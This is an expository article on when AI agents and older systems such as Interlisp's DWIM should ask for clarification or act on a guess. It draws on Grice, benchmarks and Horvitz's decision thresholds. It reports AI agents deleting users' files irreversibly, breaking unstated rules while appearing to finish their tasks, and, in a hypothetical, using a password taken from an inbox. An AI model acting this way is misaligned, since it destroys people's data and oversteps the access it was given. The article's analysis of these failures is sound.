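# Asking for Clarification or Acting on a Best Guess: How Machines Can Avoid Taking Instructions Too Literally

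## What it means to take an instruction literally, guess at it, or ask about it

The instructions people give machines in ordinary language rarely specify every detail of what should happen. An office manager might type "delete the old reports from the shared drive" to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model and can open, move and delete files by itself. The agent can respond in three basic ways. It can follow a literal reading, doing whatever the words cover regardless of what the manager wanted. It can act on a best guess, the reading it judges she most likely intended. Or it can ask her a clarifying question.

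Suppose a manager tells an agent to delete the old reports. Under a literal reading, the agent deletes every old file that is a report, including the 2015 annual report that the auditors still open each spring, but keeps a stale file named "Q2 summary" because the word "report" appears nowhere in it. An agent acting on its best guess behaves more like a colleague and deletes a folder of drafts that nobody has opened in two years. The manager will probably be pleased, but if the guess is wrong, she finds out when someone goes looking for a deleted file. Asking "Only the drafts, or the final versions too?" avoids both mistakes but interrupts the manager, and if she is in a meeting, the job waits until she comes out.

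Even a literal reading can require a guess. "Old" doesn't specify a cut-off date, so a system that sticks to the words still has to choose one. It may not tell the user that it has guessed, either. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a query and write a long answer, sorts their replies to incomplete queries into three groups: the agent asked, the agent stated an assumption and went ahead, or the agent showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. An agent in the last group has still settled on some reading of the query, without telling the user which one.

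### Four ways words and wishes come apart

The manager's sentence can miss her intended meaning (what she wanted done) for several reasons, and the reason affects whether a question would help.

Suppose the drive holds one folder of sales reports and another of incident reports. "The old reports" is then ambiguous, because it could mean either set. A request is underspecified when it lacks a detail that the task needs, as hers does because she never said how old. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw much the same distinction in *LHAW*, a benchmark that removes details from long tasks. They define an ambiguous request as one with several valid interpretations that each lead to a complete answer, and an underspecified request as one that lacks information the agent must get before it can succeed. The system can ask her to choose between the two folders, but there is no short list of possible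 cut-off dates, so it has to ask an open question or propose a date.

Many omissions are harmless. Pu and colleagues run agents on tasks with information removed, and call a task "outcome-critical" if agents consistently fail without that information. They class the other tasks as "divergent" or "benign", depending on how the agents behaved and whether their runs ended in different states. If every report on the shared drive dates from either 2012 or last week, it doesn't matter that the manager didn't specify an age, because any sensible cut-off removes the same files.

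A slip is an instruction that is unambiguous and complete but wrong, as when the manager types "shared drive" but means the archive drive. A machine can detect a slip when the words don't fit the circumstances, for instance when the shared drive has no reports on it. DWIM (Do What I Mean), the error-correcting facility of the Interlisp programming system, handled slips of this kind, such as a misspelt name that matched nothing. But if the shared drive also holds old reports, nothing looks wrong. If the machine then asks how old the reports should be, the manager will answer sincerely and the mistake will remain.

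The remaining gap is the unforeseen case. Suppose one of the old reports is under a legal hold, an order to preserve records because of a lawsuit, and nobody has told the manager. She wants every report from before 2020 deleted, and she has said so clearly. She would still be appalled to find this one gone, because knowing about the hold would have changed what she wanted. A system that understood her intention perfectly would delete the file. To save it, the system has to notice the hold and tell her.

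*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring these differences. It has 48 practical computer tasks, each with a complete version and six defective ones in which the goal, the context (which files and sources to use) or the constraints (what the agent may touch) were either ambiguous or missing. Five models, each tested in four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with context and runs its tools), made 20,160 runs in all. Automatic checks recorded whether the agent finished the intended task and, separately, whether it kept to the intended rules.

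| What the instruction lacked | Finished the task (%) | Kept the rules (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraint missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

When an instruction leaves out the goal, the work mostly stalls, and a person can see that. The figures somewhat overstate the damage, because some agents stopped to ask and the experimenters didn't reply. When an instruction leaves out a constraint, agents break the unstated rule almost every time, but they finish as often as they do with full instructions, so the person who gave the instruction sees completed work.

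The checks behind the 4.7% figure applied rules that the agents had never received, and the designers had deliberately put restricted tools within reach. The figure therefore does not measure disobedience and would not carry over to an office where forbidden routes are rare. An omitted constraint also differs slightly from the legal hold, because in *AM-Bench* the imagined requester has the rule in mind and fails to state it. But the two look alike to the agent, since neither request contains any trace of the rule. Agents seldom asked for clarification in these conditions. Huang and colleagues estimate that if every agent that did ask had then performed as it did with full instructions, compliance in the missing-constraint runs would have risen only to 9.4%.

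### How listeners recover more than the words say

People cope with most incomplete requests without noticing. Someone who hears "Could you close the door?" usually closes it rather than answering yes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* observes. The philosopher H. P. Grice gave the classic account of how this works in lectures at Harvard in 1967, part of which was published as *Logic and Conversation* (1975). His cooperative principle starts from the idea that conversation is, to some degree, a joint effort with a purpose both parties recognise, and that each expects the other to contribute what the purpose requires at that point. He divided the principle into more specific maxims: give as much information as the purpose needs and no more, say only what you believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear.

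Listeners use the principle to infer what a speaker means beyond the literal words. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply literally gives only the garage's location, but it would be pointless if the passer-by thought the garage was shut. The driver therefore concludes that it is probably open and has petrol to sell. Grice calls this conclusion a conversational implicature.

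He wrote the maxims as though the aim of talk were to exchange information, but he admitted that this was too narrow and wanted to extend the scheme to talk that aims at "influencing or directing the actions of others", which includes instructions. He also pointed out that the same expectations govern purely practical help. For example, a person mending a car who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, not two or six. By similar reasoning, an agent can infer from the manager's sentence that she wants the drive tidied, that she would have said so if she had meant only one client's reports, and that she does not expect to lose accounts the office still uses.

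According to Grice, a hearer reasoning this way relies on the conventional meaning of the words and what they refer to, the cooperative principle, the context, background knowledge, and the assumption that all of this is available to both parties and that both know it is. That last assumption is the most likely to fail when the hearer is a machine. An agent that started work this morning can read the file names but may not know that the auditors come every spring, and the manager, used to colleagues who do know, sees no reason to mention it.

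His account also helps explain why slips and unforeseen cases are harder than ambiguity. Inferring what someone meant from what she said assumes that she chose her words on purpose, and in a slip she didn't. In the legal hold case, the manager herself doesn't know the relevant fact, so reasoning about what she meant won't reveal it.

Linguists and philosophers have argued over the details ever since. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on implicature describes neo-Gricean theories, which modify Grice's principles, and relevance theories, which replace them with a single principle of communicative efficiency. It also lists unresolved problems with such principles, including that they predict implicatures nobody intends, conflict with one another, and often fail to pick out one meaning. Grice conceded something close to the last of these. If several explanations would each make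 a remark consistent with the assumption that the speaker is cooperating, what the speaker implied is indeterminate. So a listener can reason correctly and still be left with two readings, at which point a cooperative listener asks which one the speaker meant.

### The genie who grants the words

The genie of folklore grants a wish exactly as worded, to the regret of the person who made it. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan apply this idea to AI agents in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026). They write that if you ask a friend for coffee, the friend will pour or buy you a cup, not bring a bag of raw beans or snatch a stranger's cup, although your request rules out neither. They also borrow an exchange from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which an answer is true but useless to anyone who is thirsty. A person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator,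 is told there is, cannot find it, and then learns that it is in the cells of the eggplant.

Schneier and Raghavan propose to measure how far an agent's conduct departs from what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. They distinguish two kinds of departure. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who gave Midas his golden touch, does something that fits the wording of the request but isn't what the person meant. For example, it wipes the auditors' archive because those reports are old, when the manager only had certain drafts in mind. A "golem" genie does what the person meant but overrides whatever is in the way. It deletes exactly the drafts the manager had in mind, but gets at the locked ones with a password it found in someone's inbox. The measure excludes plain errors, such as supplying second-quarter figures for the third quarter. Schneier and Raghavan also warn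 against relying on the score alone, since a system could score perfectly by refusing every task or asking the user an excessive number of clarifying questions.

Wording a wish more carefully does not solve the problem, as Eliezer Yudkowsky explains in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He imagines a man who wants his mother out of a burning building and has a device, the Outcome Pump, that brings about whatever outcome he specifies. The man asks for her to be far from the building, and the device uses an explosion to move her. He forbids explosions, and she falls from a window. Each restriction rules out one bad outcome but leaves others possible, and he cannot list them all in advance because people never consider the plans they would reject at once. Schneier and Raghavan, in *AIs as Modern Genies*, make the same point about Midas, who got what he asked for and could not have set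 out every restriction beforehand. A reader commenting on that essay suggested telling the machine not to do things no reasonable person would want. That might work, but it doesn't specify what those things are, so the machine must still guess at the intended meaning.

A complete instruction would not be worth having either. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) recall Borges's story of cartographers whose perfectly accurate map grew to the size of the empire and became useless. They argue that a good request states what is essential and leaves the rest implicit, and that people go wrong when they leave essential things unsaid. What is essential depends on the purpose. The wood of the table hardly matters in a picture of a family at breakfast, unless the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

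### Questions, confirmations and undo

Systems check with people in several ways that are easy to confuse. A system asks a clarifying question before it has settled on an interpretation, and the answer gives it information it lacked. It asks for confirmation afterwards, when it has already chosen an action and needs a yes or no, as in "Delete 214 files from the shared drive?" Researchers don't always separate the two. Huang and colleagues cite a benchmark, AppWorld-UL, that tests clarification and approval seeking as distinct skills, but their own count of clarification requests includes requests for permission.

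Confirmation can catch mistakes that questions miss. The manager who typed the wrong drive has a fair chance of noticing when she reads its name in the prompt, or when she sees 214 files and expected a dozen. But this only works if the description reveals the mistake, and she will click yes if the prompt leaves out the legal hold.

The system can also act, say what it has done, and offer to reverse it: "I moved 214 reports to the trash, where they will stay for 30 days." Grice similarly remarked that he expects a partner in a practical task to make clear what they are contributing. This approach takes almost none of the manager's attention, and because nobody has to foresee the problem, it can help even with the legal hold. But it depends on someone noticing the problem in time and on the undo working.

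In September 2026 a developer told a coding agent to make repairs on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the old test folder the agent had to clear out contained 614 "junctions", Windows folders that point to another location, and that these led to the live files. The clean-up deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. No clarifying question would have helped, since the instruction was plain and the agent had understood it. If the agent had asked whether to empty the old test folder, the developer would very likely have said yes. He could not restore his work from Git, his version-control system, because the deletion had also destroyed the copies stored there. The story comes from the developer's own Reddit post, since deleted, so the details have not been independently verified.

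Other owners recovered their files because copies survived where the agent could not delete them. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* describes an agent that deleted 15 years of family photographs while tidying a desktop. The photographs were not in the trash, and the family got them back only because Apple's cloud service could restore an earlier backup. In November 2026, an agent asked to renumber pages erased a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) attributes their recovery to Dropbox's version history.

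## Do What I Mean in Interlisp: guessing, telling the user, and undoing

Programmers relied on undo to make guessing safe long before AI agents existed. Around 1970 Warren Teitelman, of the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, added DWIM ("Do What I Mean") to the firm's version of Lisp, a programming language popular with AI researchers. DWIM replaced a mistyped name with the one the user had probably intended, printed a message about the change and carried on. The user could reverse the change with a separate command, UNDO. Teitelman moved to Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1972, and he and his colleagues renamed the Lisp system Interlisp.

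In *History of Interlisp* (2008), Teitelman recalls his dismay when he started programming in 1960 and the FORTRAN compiler rejected a program because he had misspelt DIMENSION on line 70, which he compares to a parent sending a child to his room. He saw no reason for the compiler to stop if it could identify the word he meant. The idea for DWIM came to him one night at a teletype whose keys stuck and kept doubling his letters. He reasoned that any competent Lisp programmer watching over his shoulder would have understood what he was typing, even without knowing what the program was for, so the computer should be able to as well.

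Teitelman also thought people's time was worth more than the computer's. In *Automated programmering* (1972), he explains that retyping a misspelt request is only a small annoyance, but a user who is thinking several steps ahead loses his train of thought when he has to go back. Eric Horvitz later turned this kind of trade-off into probability thresholds for acting, asking or doing nothing.

The colleague looking over the user's shoulder is a modest standard, because he knows Lisp and can see the screen but doesn't know what the user is trying to achieve. DWIM could therefore work out which word the user had meant to type, but it couldn't determine whether typing that word was a good idea.

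Sources disagree about when DWIM appeared. Teitelman's history gives 1970, while Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual* gives 1968. In a footnote to *A Display Oriented Programmer's Assistant* (1977), Teitelman wrote that he began work in 1969 on the simple spelling corrector that grew into DWIM. The 1968 date may refer to his earlier system PILOT. According to the abstract of Teitelman's *Toward a Programming Laboratory* (1969), PILOT also took corrective action when a program hit an error, but followed instructions the user had given in advance.

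### From an undefined name to a correction

When the Lisp interpreter reached a variable with no value or a function with no definition, it called a routine named FAULTEVAL (or, in some cases, FAULTAPPLY), which normally raised an error. Turning on DWIM replaced this routine with one that first tried to repair the mistake.

The *DWIM* chapter of the Interlisp-D Reference Manual, which covers the Medley version of Interlisp, lists the repairs in the order DWIM tried them. For an undefined variable, DWIM checked early whether the name contained a digit that shared a key with a parenthesis, because the user might have failed to press Shift. It then applied any rules the user had added. After that it tried spelling correction, starting with the variables of the function where the error occurred. If nothing worked, or the user rejected the correction, Lisp raised the error as if DWIM had never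 run.

The spelling corrector compared the bad name with a short list of likely candidates. DWIM kept separate lists for functions and variables, and added names to them as the user typed, defined or edited things. Each list held a limited number of recent names, usually 30, and dropped the oldest when full, but names that DWIM had used as corrections stayed permanently. In one long session that Teitelman measured, the corrector considered only about five words per attempt, because it tried frequently misspelt names first and skipped any that were obviously too long or too short.

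It scored each candidate by counting the disagreements between the two words and dividing by the length of the longer one:

closeness = 100 × (1 − disagreements ÷ length of the longer word)

CONX differs from CONS in one letter of four, so it scores 75. The usual threshold was 70, so a four-letter word could have one wrong letter, but a three-letter word could not, because it would score 67. Longer words could contain more mistakes. PRTTYPRNT lacks two of the eleven letters in PRETTYPRINT and scores 82, while CS lacks two of the four in CONS and scores 50. Some common typing mistakes, including a doubled letter or a single swap of neighbouring letters, do not lower the score, so NAD scores 100 against AND.

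If two candidates tied, the corrector by default chose neither, however high they scored. CONZ, for example, scores 75 against both CONS, which builds lists, and COND, which chooses between alternatives. Either would pass the threshold alone, but with both on the list the corrector returned nothing and the user got the ordinary error. In such cases DWIM neither guessed nor asked the user which word they meant. The corrector also had a setting that took the first tied word and another that returned all of them, which a programmer could have used to ask "CONS or COND?"

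When DWIM found an acceptable correction, it resumed the computation as though no error had occurred. It also rewrote the faulty expression in the user's program where possible, so the same mistake would not stop the program again.

### A factorial function with five mistakes

An early Interlisp manual chapter, *Automatic Error Correction*, demonstrates all this on a function called FACT, which should compute factorials. The user types:

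```
(FACT (LAMBDA (N) (COND
((ZEROP N9 1) ((T (ITIMS N (FACCT 8SUB1 N]
```

The function should return 1 if N is zero and otherwise multiply N by the factorial of N minus 1. ITIMS should be ITIMES, the multiplication function, and FACCT should be FACT. On this keyboard the parentheses shared keys with 8 and 9, so N9 should be N followed by a closing parenthesis, and 8SUB1 should be an opening parenthesis followed by SUB1, which subtracts one. An extra parenthesis also precedes the T that begins the last clause.

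Before running the function, the user asks to see it but misspells both the command and the function's name, typing PRETTYPRNT and FACCT. No function called PRETTYPRNT exists, so Lisp calls DWIM, which prints "=PRETTYPRINT" and runs that instead. The misspelled FACCT would not cause a Lisp error, because PRETTYPRINT would normally report that it could not print FACCT and then finish. The designers therefore made PRETTYPRINT call the spelling corrector itself whenever it received a name with no definition.

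The user then asks for the factorial of 3. Lisp runs into the five mistakes one after another, and the manual shows the same run in both of DWIM's modes, TRUSTING and CAUTIOUS.

| Mistake | Correction | TRUSTING mode | CAUTIOUS mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| `N9` | `N )` | User approves | User approves |
| Extra parenthesis before `T` | Remove it | DWIM corrects it at once | User approves |
| `ITIMS` | `ITIMES` | DWIM corrects it at once | User doesn't reply; DWIM corrects it |
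| `FACCT` | `FACT` | DWIM corrects it at once | User doesn't reply; DWIM corrects it |
| `8SUB1` | `( SUB1` | User approves | User refuses; the program stops |

In TRUSTING mode the run ends with the right answer, 6, and leaves a repaired function behind:

```
(FACT
  [LAMBDA (N)
    (COND
      ((ZEROP N)
        1)
      (T (ITIMES N (FACT (SUB1 N])
```

The CAUTIOUS run stops at the last correction because the user refused it. Lisp suspends the program there so the user can fix it by hand.

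### When DWIM asked for approval

By default, Interlisp ran in CAUTIOUS mode, in which DWIM asked for approval before changing a user's program. In TRUSTING mode, it made most such changes immediately. In both modes, DWIM corrected commands typed for immediate execution without asking. A few kinds of correction always needed approval, such as separating two words that the user had run together or replacing a digit with a parenthesis. The manual doesn't explain these exceptions, but a missing parenthesis changes the structure of a whole expression, so a wrong repair could affect much more than one word.

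Nearly all of DWIM's questions were confirmation requests, but one came closer to a clarifying question. When DWIM moved a misplaced final clause back inside a conditional, it could not always tell whether the program would have reached that clause, so it asked the user whether to continue with it. In a related repair, DWIM had to run an expression a second time, and it asked first unless the expression used only functions listed as safe to run again. In this one part of the design, whether DWIM asked depended on what the action might do.

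If the user didn't answer, DWIM usually took that as approval. It waited a set number of seconds, or three times as long for a parenthesis, then typed three dots and the default answer. A user who wanted longer to think could press the space bar to make DWIM wait indefinitely. Teitelman remembers that people would start a computation, go for coffee and come back to find it finished, with several corrections made along the way.

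Accounts of the default answer differ. In the early manual, it is yes unless otherwise stated. In the Medley manual, the default for spelling corrections is also initially yes, but the user could change it, and DWIM switched to no when it corrected a program without running it. In Teitelman's history, the default depended on how close the match was. He also says that closeness, not the mode, determined whether DWIM needed approval at all. The manuals are probably the better guide to how the released software behaved, since he was writing almost forty years later, but the rules may also have changed between versions.

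*The Interlisp Programming Environment* (1981), by Teitelman and his PARC colleague Larry Masinter, uses DWIM to mean a philosophy of interface design as well as a piece of software. They thought a system should interpret unrecognised input reasonably and fill in reasonable values for details the user had left out, without stopping the user to ask for an obvious correction or detail.

Teitelman's 1977 paper gives an example that involves no error. A user points to roughly where he wants a menu, but there it would cover parts of two other windows, so the system moves it clear of them. If the system guessed wrong and he wants the overlap, he can position the menu exactly with one more movement of the mouse, so asking him first would be pointless.

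### Why a wrong guess was supposed to do no harm

*Automatic Error Correction* makes a similar case for DWIM itself. If DWIM corrects a name wrongly, the user loses almost nothing, because the error had already stopped the program and he would have had to fix it himself without DWIM. He sees the message announcing the correction, interrupts the computation, reverses the change with UNDO and makes the repair. The manual calls this the "benign quality" that makes DWIM valuable.

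A footnote adds the exception that a wrong correction might start a computation that destroys information before the user could interrupt it. The designers had "not yet had such an incident occur". The *DWIM* chapter of the 1983 manual retains the footnote. The Medley manual moves the exception into the main text and keeps the assurance that it had never happened.

The argument matters less if wrong corrections are very rare. The early manual claims that they almost never happened, citing experience with perhaps fifty users, but gives no error rate. Teitelman's 1972 paper counts spelling corrections in 11 sessions by eight users but doesn't record how many were wrong. The Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang, says in its entry *DWIM* that the facility suited Teitelman's own typing mistakes and often miscorrected other people's. He had made some allowance for other typists by giving Interlisp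 a setting for fast typists, who swap letters more often. It raised the score of IPULX against IPLUS from 60 to 80, enough to pass the threshold.

Even if wrong corrections were rare, the claim that they did no harm depended on someone watching. The timed default was most useful when the user was out getting coffee, but then he could not interrupt a wrong correction. He might return to find that the program had been running for ten minutes after one, whereas without DWIM it would have stopped at the error with its data intact.

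Medley's version of DWIM made a few changes without telling the user, despite the manual's promise that it always would. For example, it silently expanded an apostrophe into the longer expression it stands for. Such shorthand was standard and left little room for a wrong guess.

A more serious limit was that UNDO could not necessarily reverse everything a program had done after DWIM edited it, although it could always reverse the edit itself. Teitelman's 1972 paper explains that UNDO relied on saving the old contents of a variable or list before they were changed. Users could undo one operation without disturbing later ones, and could undo an undo. Interlisp saved this information automatically for commands that users typed. But saving it took time, so each basic operation that changed data also had a version that saved nothing, and programmers could choose that version for operations they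 repeated often.

### The programmer who typed `delete *$`

The Jargon File entry includes a story that closely fits the manual's exception. The story is undated and doesn't name the victim, so it should count only as an anecdote.

Teitelman had added a DWIM feature to the command interpreter at PARC, the program that carried out typed commands such as deleting files. The text editor there named its backup copies by adding a dollar sign to the original file name. A programmer who needed disk space typed `delete *$` to delete every file whose name ended in a dollar sign. The interpreter reported that there were none and that it assumed he meant `delete *`, then began to delete every file on the disk. He forced the machine to stop after losing about half a dozen files.

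He wanted to delete any leftover backups, and there weren't any. The literal reading of his command matched that intention and would have deleted nothing, so the error came entirely from the guess.

The first step of the no-harm argument therefore fails, because no error had stopped him. When a program calls an undefined function, Lisp has nothing to run, and a typing mistake is by far the most likely cause. The feature also treated a search that found no old backups as a sign of a mistake, although that is an ordinary result. If it had reported that there were no matching files, he would have had nothing to repair.

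The interpreter announced its guess, which probably saved most of his files. But it started deleting right after the message, so he could only limit the damage, not prevent it. He apparently couldn't undo the deletions, since the entry describes the files as lost. Interlisp's UNDO restored data that Lisp had saved before changing it, and nothing in the story suggests that the command interpreter had saved copies of the files.

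CAUTIOUS mode would not have protected him if the interpreter followed Interlisp's rules, because he had typed the command for immediate execution. Under those rules, the need for approval depended mainly on whether a correction would change a stored program, so a mistyped delete command was treated the same as a mistyped print command.

Interlisp's spelling score might have saved him. The strings `*$` and `*` differ in one of two characters, so they score 50, well below the usual threshold. The command interpreter may have used a different rule, though, since the entry doesn't explain how it chose its correction.

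It isn't clear how to reconcile the story with the manual's assurance that no such incident had occurred. The assurance may have been written before the incident and left unchanged in later editions, or it may not have been meant to cover a feature outside Interlisp itself. The story may also have been exaggerated in retelling.

A wrong guess can also do damage later, through a command that is itself correct. In a 2020 discussion of an old Unix shell on a Unix history mailing list, Doug McIlroy, who had led the Bell Labs group where Unix began, called silent correction "a terrible idea". Another member, Larry, agreed and sketched an example, which Corderoy's reply, *V9 shell* (2020), quotes alongside the `delete *$` story. A user asks to move to a directory whose contents he wants to delete, but the shell corrects the name and moves him to a different one. He then types the command to delete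 everything in the current directory. The move alone is harmless and easy to reverse, and the delete command contains no mistake, but together they erase the wrong files. Announcing the correction would help only if he read the announcement before typing the second command.

### Instructions that raise no error

DWIM needed some sign that a name was wrong before it tried to correct it. Usually this was a Lisp error, although PRETTYPRINT and some other commands called the spelling corrector themselves when they could not find a name. If every name matched something, the corrector did not run.

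Teitelman's 1972 paper contains an example, although he uses it to explain UNDO. A user wants to remove a property, a labelled piece of data, from every member of a list called ELEMENTS, but he names the list ELTS instead. Both lists exist and the command is well formed, so DWIM never runs, and Lisp carries out the command and destroys information he needed. He has to notice the mistake himself, type UNDO, and repeat the command with the right name.

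The office manager makes the same kind of slip when she types "shared drive" but means the archive drive. A better spelling corrector would not catch this kind of slip, because nothing is misspelled, and neither would asking the user to approve every correction, because DWIM would have no correction to propose. Likewise, an AI agent that misunderstands a request and deletes the wrong folder can be running a valid command.

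Teitelman called the system a first step towards more intelligent assistants, and hoped that later ones would represent the intent behind a request. Users could then be less specific, and the assistant could draw inferences and take more initiative. That would extend the guessing from misspelt names to whole instructions, and the assistant could guess wrong even when there was no error to correct.

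SHRDLU, a program from the same period, could find a problem in an instruction whose words were all correct. Terry Winograd wrote it at MIT around 1970, and it carried out typed English commands with a simulated robot arm on a table of toy blocks. In Winograd's best-known sample dialogue, the user tells it to grasp the pyramid. The table holds more than one, so SHRDLU replies that it doesn't understand which pyramid the user means.

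The sentence has no spelling or grammar mistakes, so DWIM's tests would have found nothing wrong with it. SHRDLU could detect the ambiguity because it compared the phrase with a complete record of the objects on the table and found several that matched. Its reply also told the user what to clarify. DWIM was less helpful with CONZ, because it found both candidates but showed the user only an error.

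When a phrase could fit several objects, SHRDLU sometimes chose one instead of objecting. Later in the dialogue, the user asks what the box contains, and the answer includes the blue pyramid. When he next asks what "the pyramid" is supported by, SHRDLU takes the phrase to mean the pyramid it has just mentioned and answers that it is the box. In another exchange, SHRDLU states what it assumes "it" refers to and goes ahead, much as DWIM did after correcting a typed command.

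It could still miss a slip. If someone meant a green pyramid but typed "the blue pyramid", it would have chosen the blue one without asking, because only one object on the table matched the description.

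## How to decide whether a question is worth asking

According to its manuals, DWIM decided whether to ask for approval mainly by the kind of correction it was about to make. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed a more general rule that weighs how likely the user is to want an action against how bad each mistake would be. He tried it in LookOut, a program that worked alongside Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that he would want to arrange an appointment or look at his calendar. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked him, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for him to check.

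*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) explains how LookOut arrived at its estimate. Horvitz used about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar, to train a text classifier, which learns from examples to sort messages. LookOut then kept learning from which messages led its user to schedule something. If a message gave no clear day, LookOut showed the most relevant week instead of picking a day, because Horvitz preferred a program that did less but got it right.

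Unlike DWIM, LookOut did not take silence as approval. If the user ignored a question, the animated character that had asked it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

### Six outcomes and two thresholds

LookOut had three possible responses, and the user either wanted an appointment or didn't, so there were six possible outcomes. Horvitz's rule uses a utility for each outcome, a number for how good it is for the user. His derivation uses symbols and a graph, so the numbers here are only illustrative.

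| LookOut's response | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the appointment | 1 | 0 |
| Asks | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| Does nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If a user wants an appointment, asking him first is slightly worse than just making it, because he has to reply. If he doesn't want one, a question is a small nuisance, and removing an unwanted appointment is a bigger one.

Let p be the probability that he wants the appointment. The expected utility of each response is the average of its two utilities, weighted by how likely each case is:

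- Acting: 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p
- Asking: 0.85 × p + 0.7 × (1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.15p
- Doing nothing: 0.4 × p + 0.9 × (1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.5p

These are three straight lines when plotted against p, and LookOut should choose the action whose line is highest. Doing nothing starts highest, at 0.9, and falls as p rises. It meets the line for asking where 0.9 − 0.5p = 0.7 + 0.15p, which gives p = 0.2 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.31. Asking is then best until 0.7 + 0.15p = p, which gives p = 0.7 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.82. So LookOut should do nothing below 0.31, ask between 0.31 and 0.82, and act above 0.82.

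If LookOut could not ask, it would switch from doing nothing to acting at p = 0.6, where both have an expected utility of 0.6. Asking at that point has an expected utility of 0.79. But if the user disliked questions enough to lower both utilities for asking by 0.2, asking would have an expected utility of only 0.59 at p = 0.6 and would not be the best response at any probability.

The threshold for acting without asking is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*), where *a* is the advantage of asking over acting when the user doesn't want the action, and *b* is the advantage of acting over asking when he does. Here, the threshold is 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.15).

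These utilities change with the situation. In Horvitz's example, an unwanted appointment window disturbs a user more when he is concentrating hard on something else, so LookOut should be surer that he wants one before opening it. A larger screen lowers the threshold for opening it, because the window is less likely to cover what he is reading. The threshold also falls if he is in a hurry, because failing to help him is then worse.

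LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that anyone who sets a threshold also implicitly chooses utilities. Suppose a user lets LookOut create an appointment without asking once the probability that he wants it reaches 0.82. He is then treating the harm of creating an unwanted appointment, rather than asking, as between four and five times the harm of asking about a wanted one, rather than creating it.

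### How undo changes the thresholds

The same calculation shows how much the value of asking depends on whether the user can reverse a mistake. In the table below, only the utility of an unwanted action changes.

| Result of an unwanted action | Utility | Do nothing below | Ask between | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One click reverses it | 0.65 | 0.29 | Never | 0.29 |
| A few clicks reverse it | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.31 and 0.40 | 0.40 |
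| It takes a long time to repair | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 and 0.82 | 0.82 |
| It causes a serious, permanent loss | −9 | 0.31 | 0.31 and 0.985 | 0.985 |

Horvitz measured utilities from zero to one, but the wider scale doesn't change the method, because the thresholds depend only on the relative sizes of the differences between utilities.

Suppose the office manager's agent is 95% sure which folder of old reports she means. With these figures, it should move the folder to the trash without asking, but ask before erasing the files permanently. Similarly, the command interpreter at PARC would have had to be more than 98% sure that the programmer who typed `delete *$` meant `delete *` before deleting anything.

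The threshold for acting rises steeply if undo works only some of the time. Suppose a few clicks will reverse an unwanted deletion nine times in ten, but one time in ten nobody notices the mistake until the trash has been emptied. An unwanted deletion then has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (−9) = −0.36, and the threshold rises from 0.40 to about 0.88.

An agent therefore needs to know which of its actions it can undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions that leave the outside world unchanged, such as reading a file, from actions that another action can exactly reverse. It classes an action as irreversible if compensating for it is impossible or would take too many resources.

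In a job with many steps, the threshold for asking can change between steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that handing off a decision is most valuable before an irreversible step, because that step can rule out better ways of continuing. The manager's agent could list the files and check their dates without asking her, then check with her before deleting anything.

### Choosing among several readings

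LookOut only had to decide whether its user wanted one particular service. The manager's agent has to consider several readings of "old reports" and several sets of files it could delete. Decision theory can compare these possibilities using the value of information, which is how much better the agent expects to do by deciding after it hears an answer than by deciding now. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to Dennis Lindley's work in 1956 and Ronald Howard's in 1966. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) treats Horvitz's choice between doing nothing, asking and acting as one instance of a more general framework of this kind.

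Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the calculation to agents built on language models. The agent starts with a belief b, which gives each possible intention θ a probability b(θ). U(θ, a) is the utility of action a if the user's intention is θ. The value of deciding now is the expected utility of the best available action:

V(b) = the largest value, over all actions a, of Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a)

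The agent then considers a question q. For each possible answer y, it works out what it would believe after hearing that answer, written b_y, and finds the best action again. It averages the results according to how likely each answer is, and subtracts the value of deciding now:

value of information of q = Σ p(y) × V(b_y) − V(b)

A question is worth asking if the expected benefit of its answer exceeds the burden of asking. If several questions qualify, the agent asks the one with the largest difference between the two, updates its belief based on the answer, and repeats the calculation.

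For example, suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the manager wants both drafts and final versions deleted, and a 10% chance that she wants only the drafts deleted. Deleting exactly what she meant is worth 1. If she meant both, deleting only the drafts is worth 0.6, because some of the work is done. If she meant only the drafts, deleting the final versions as well is worth −9.

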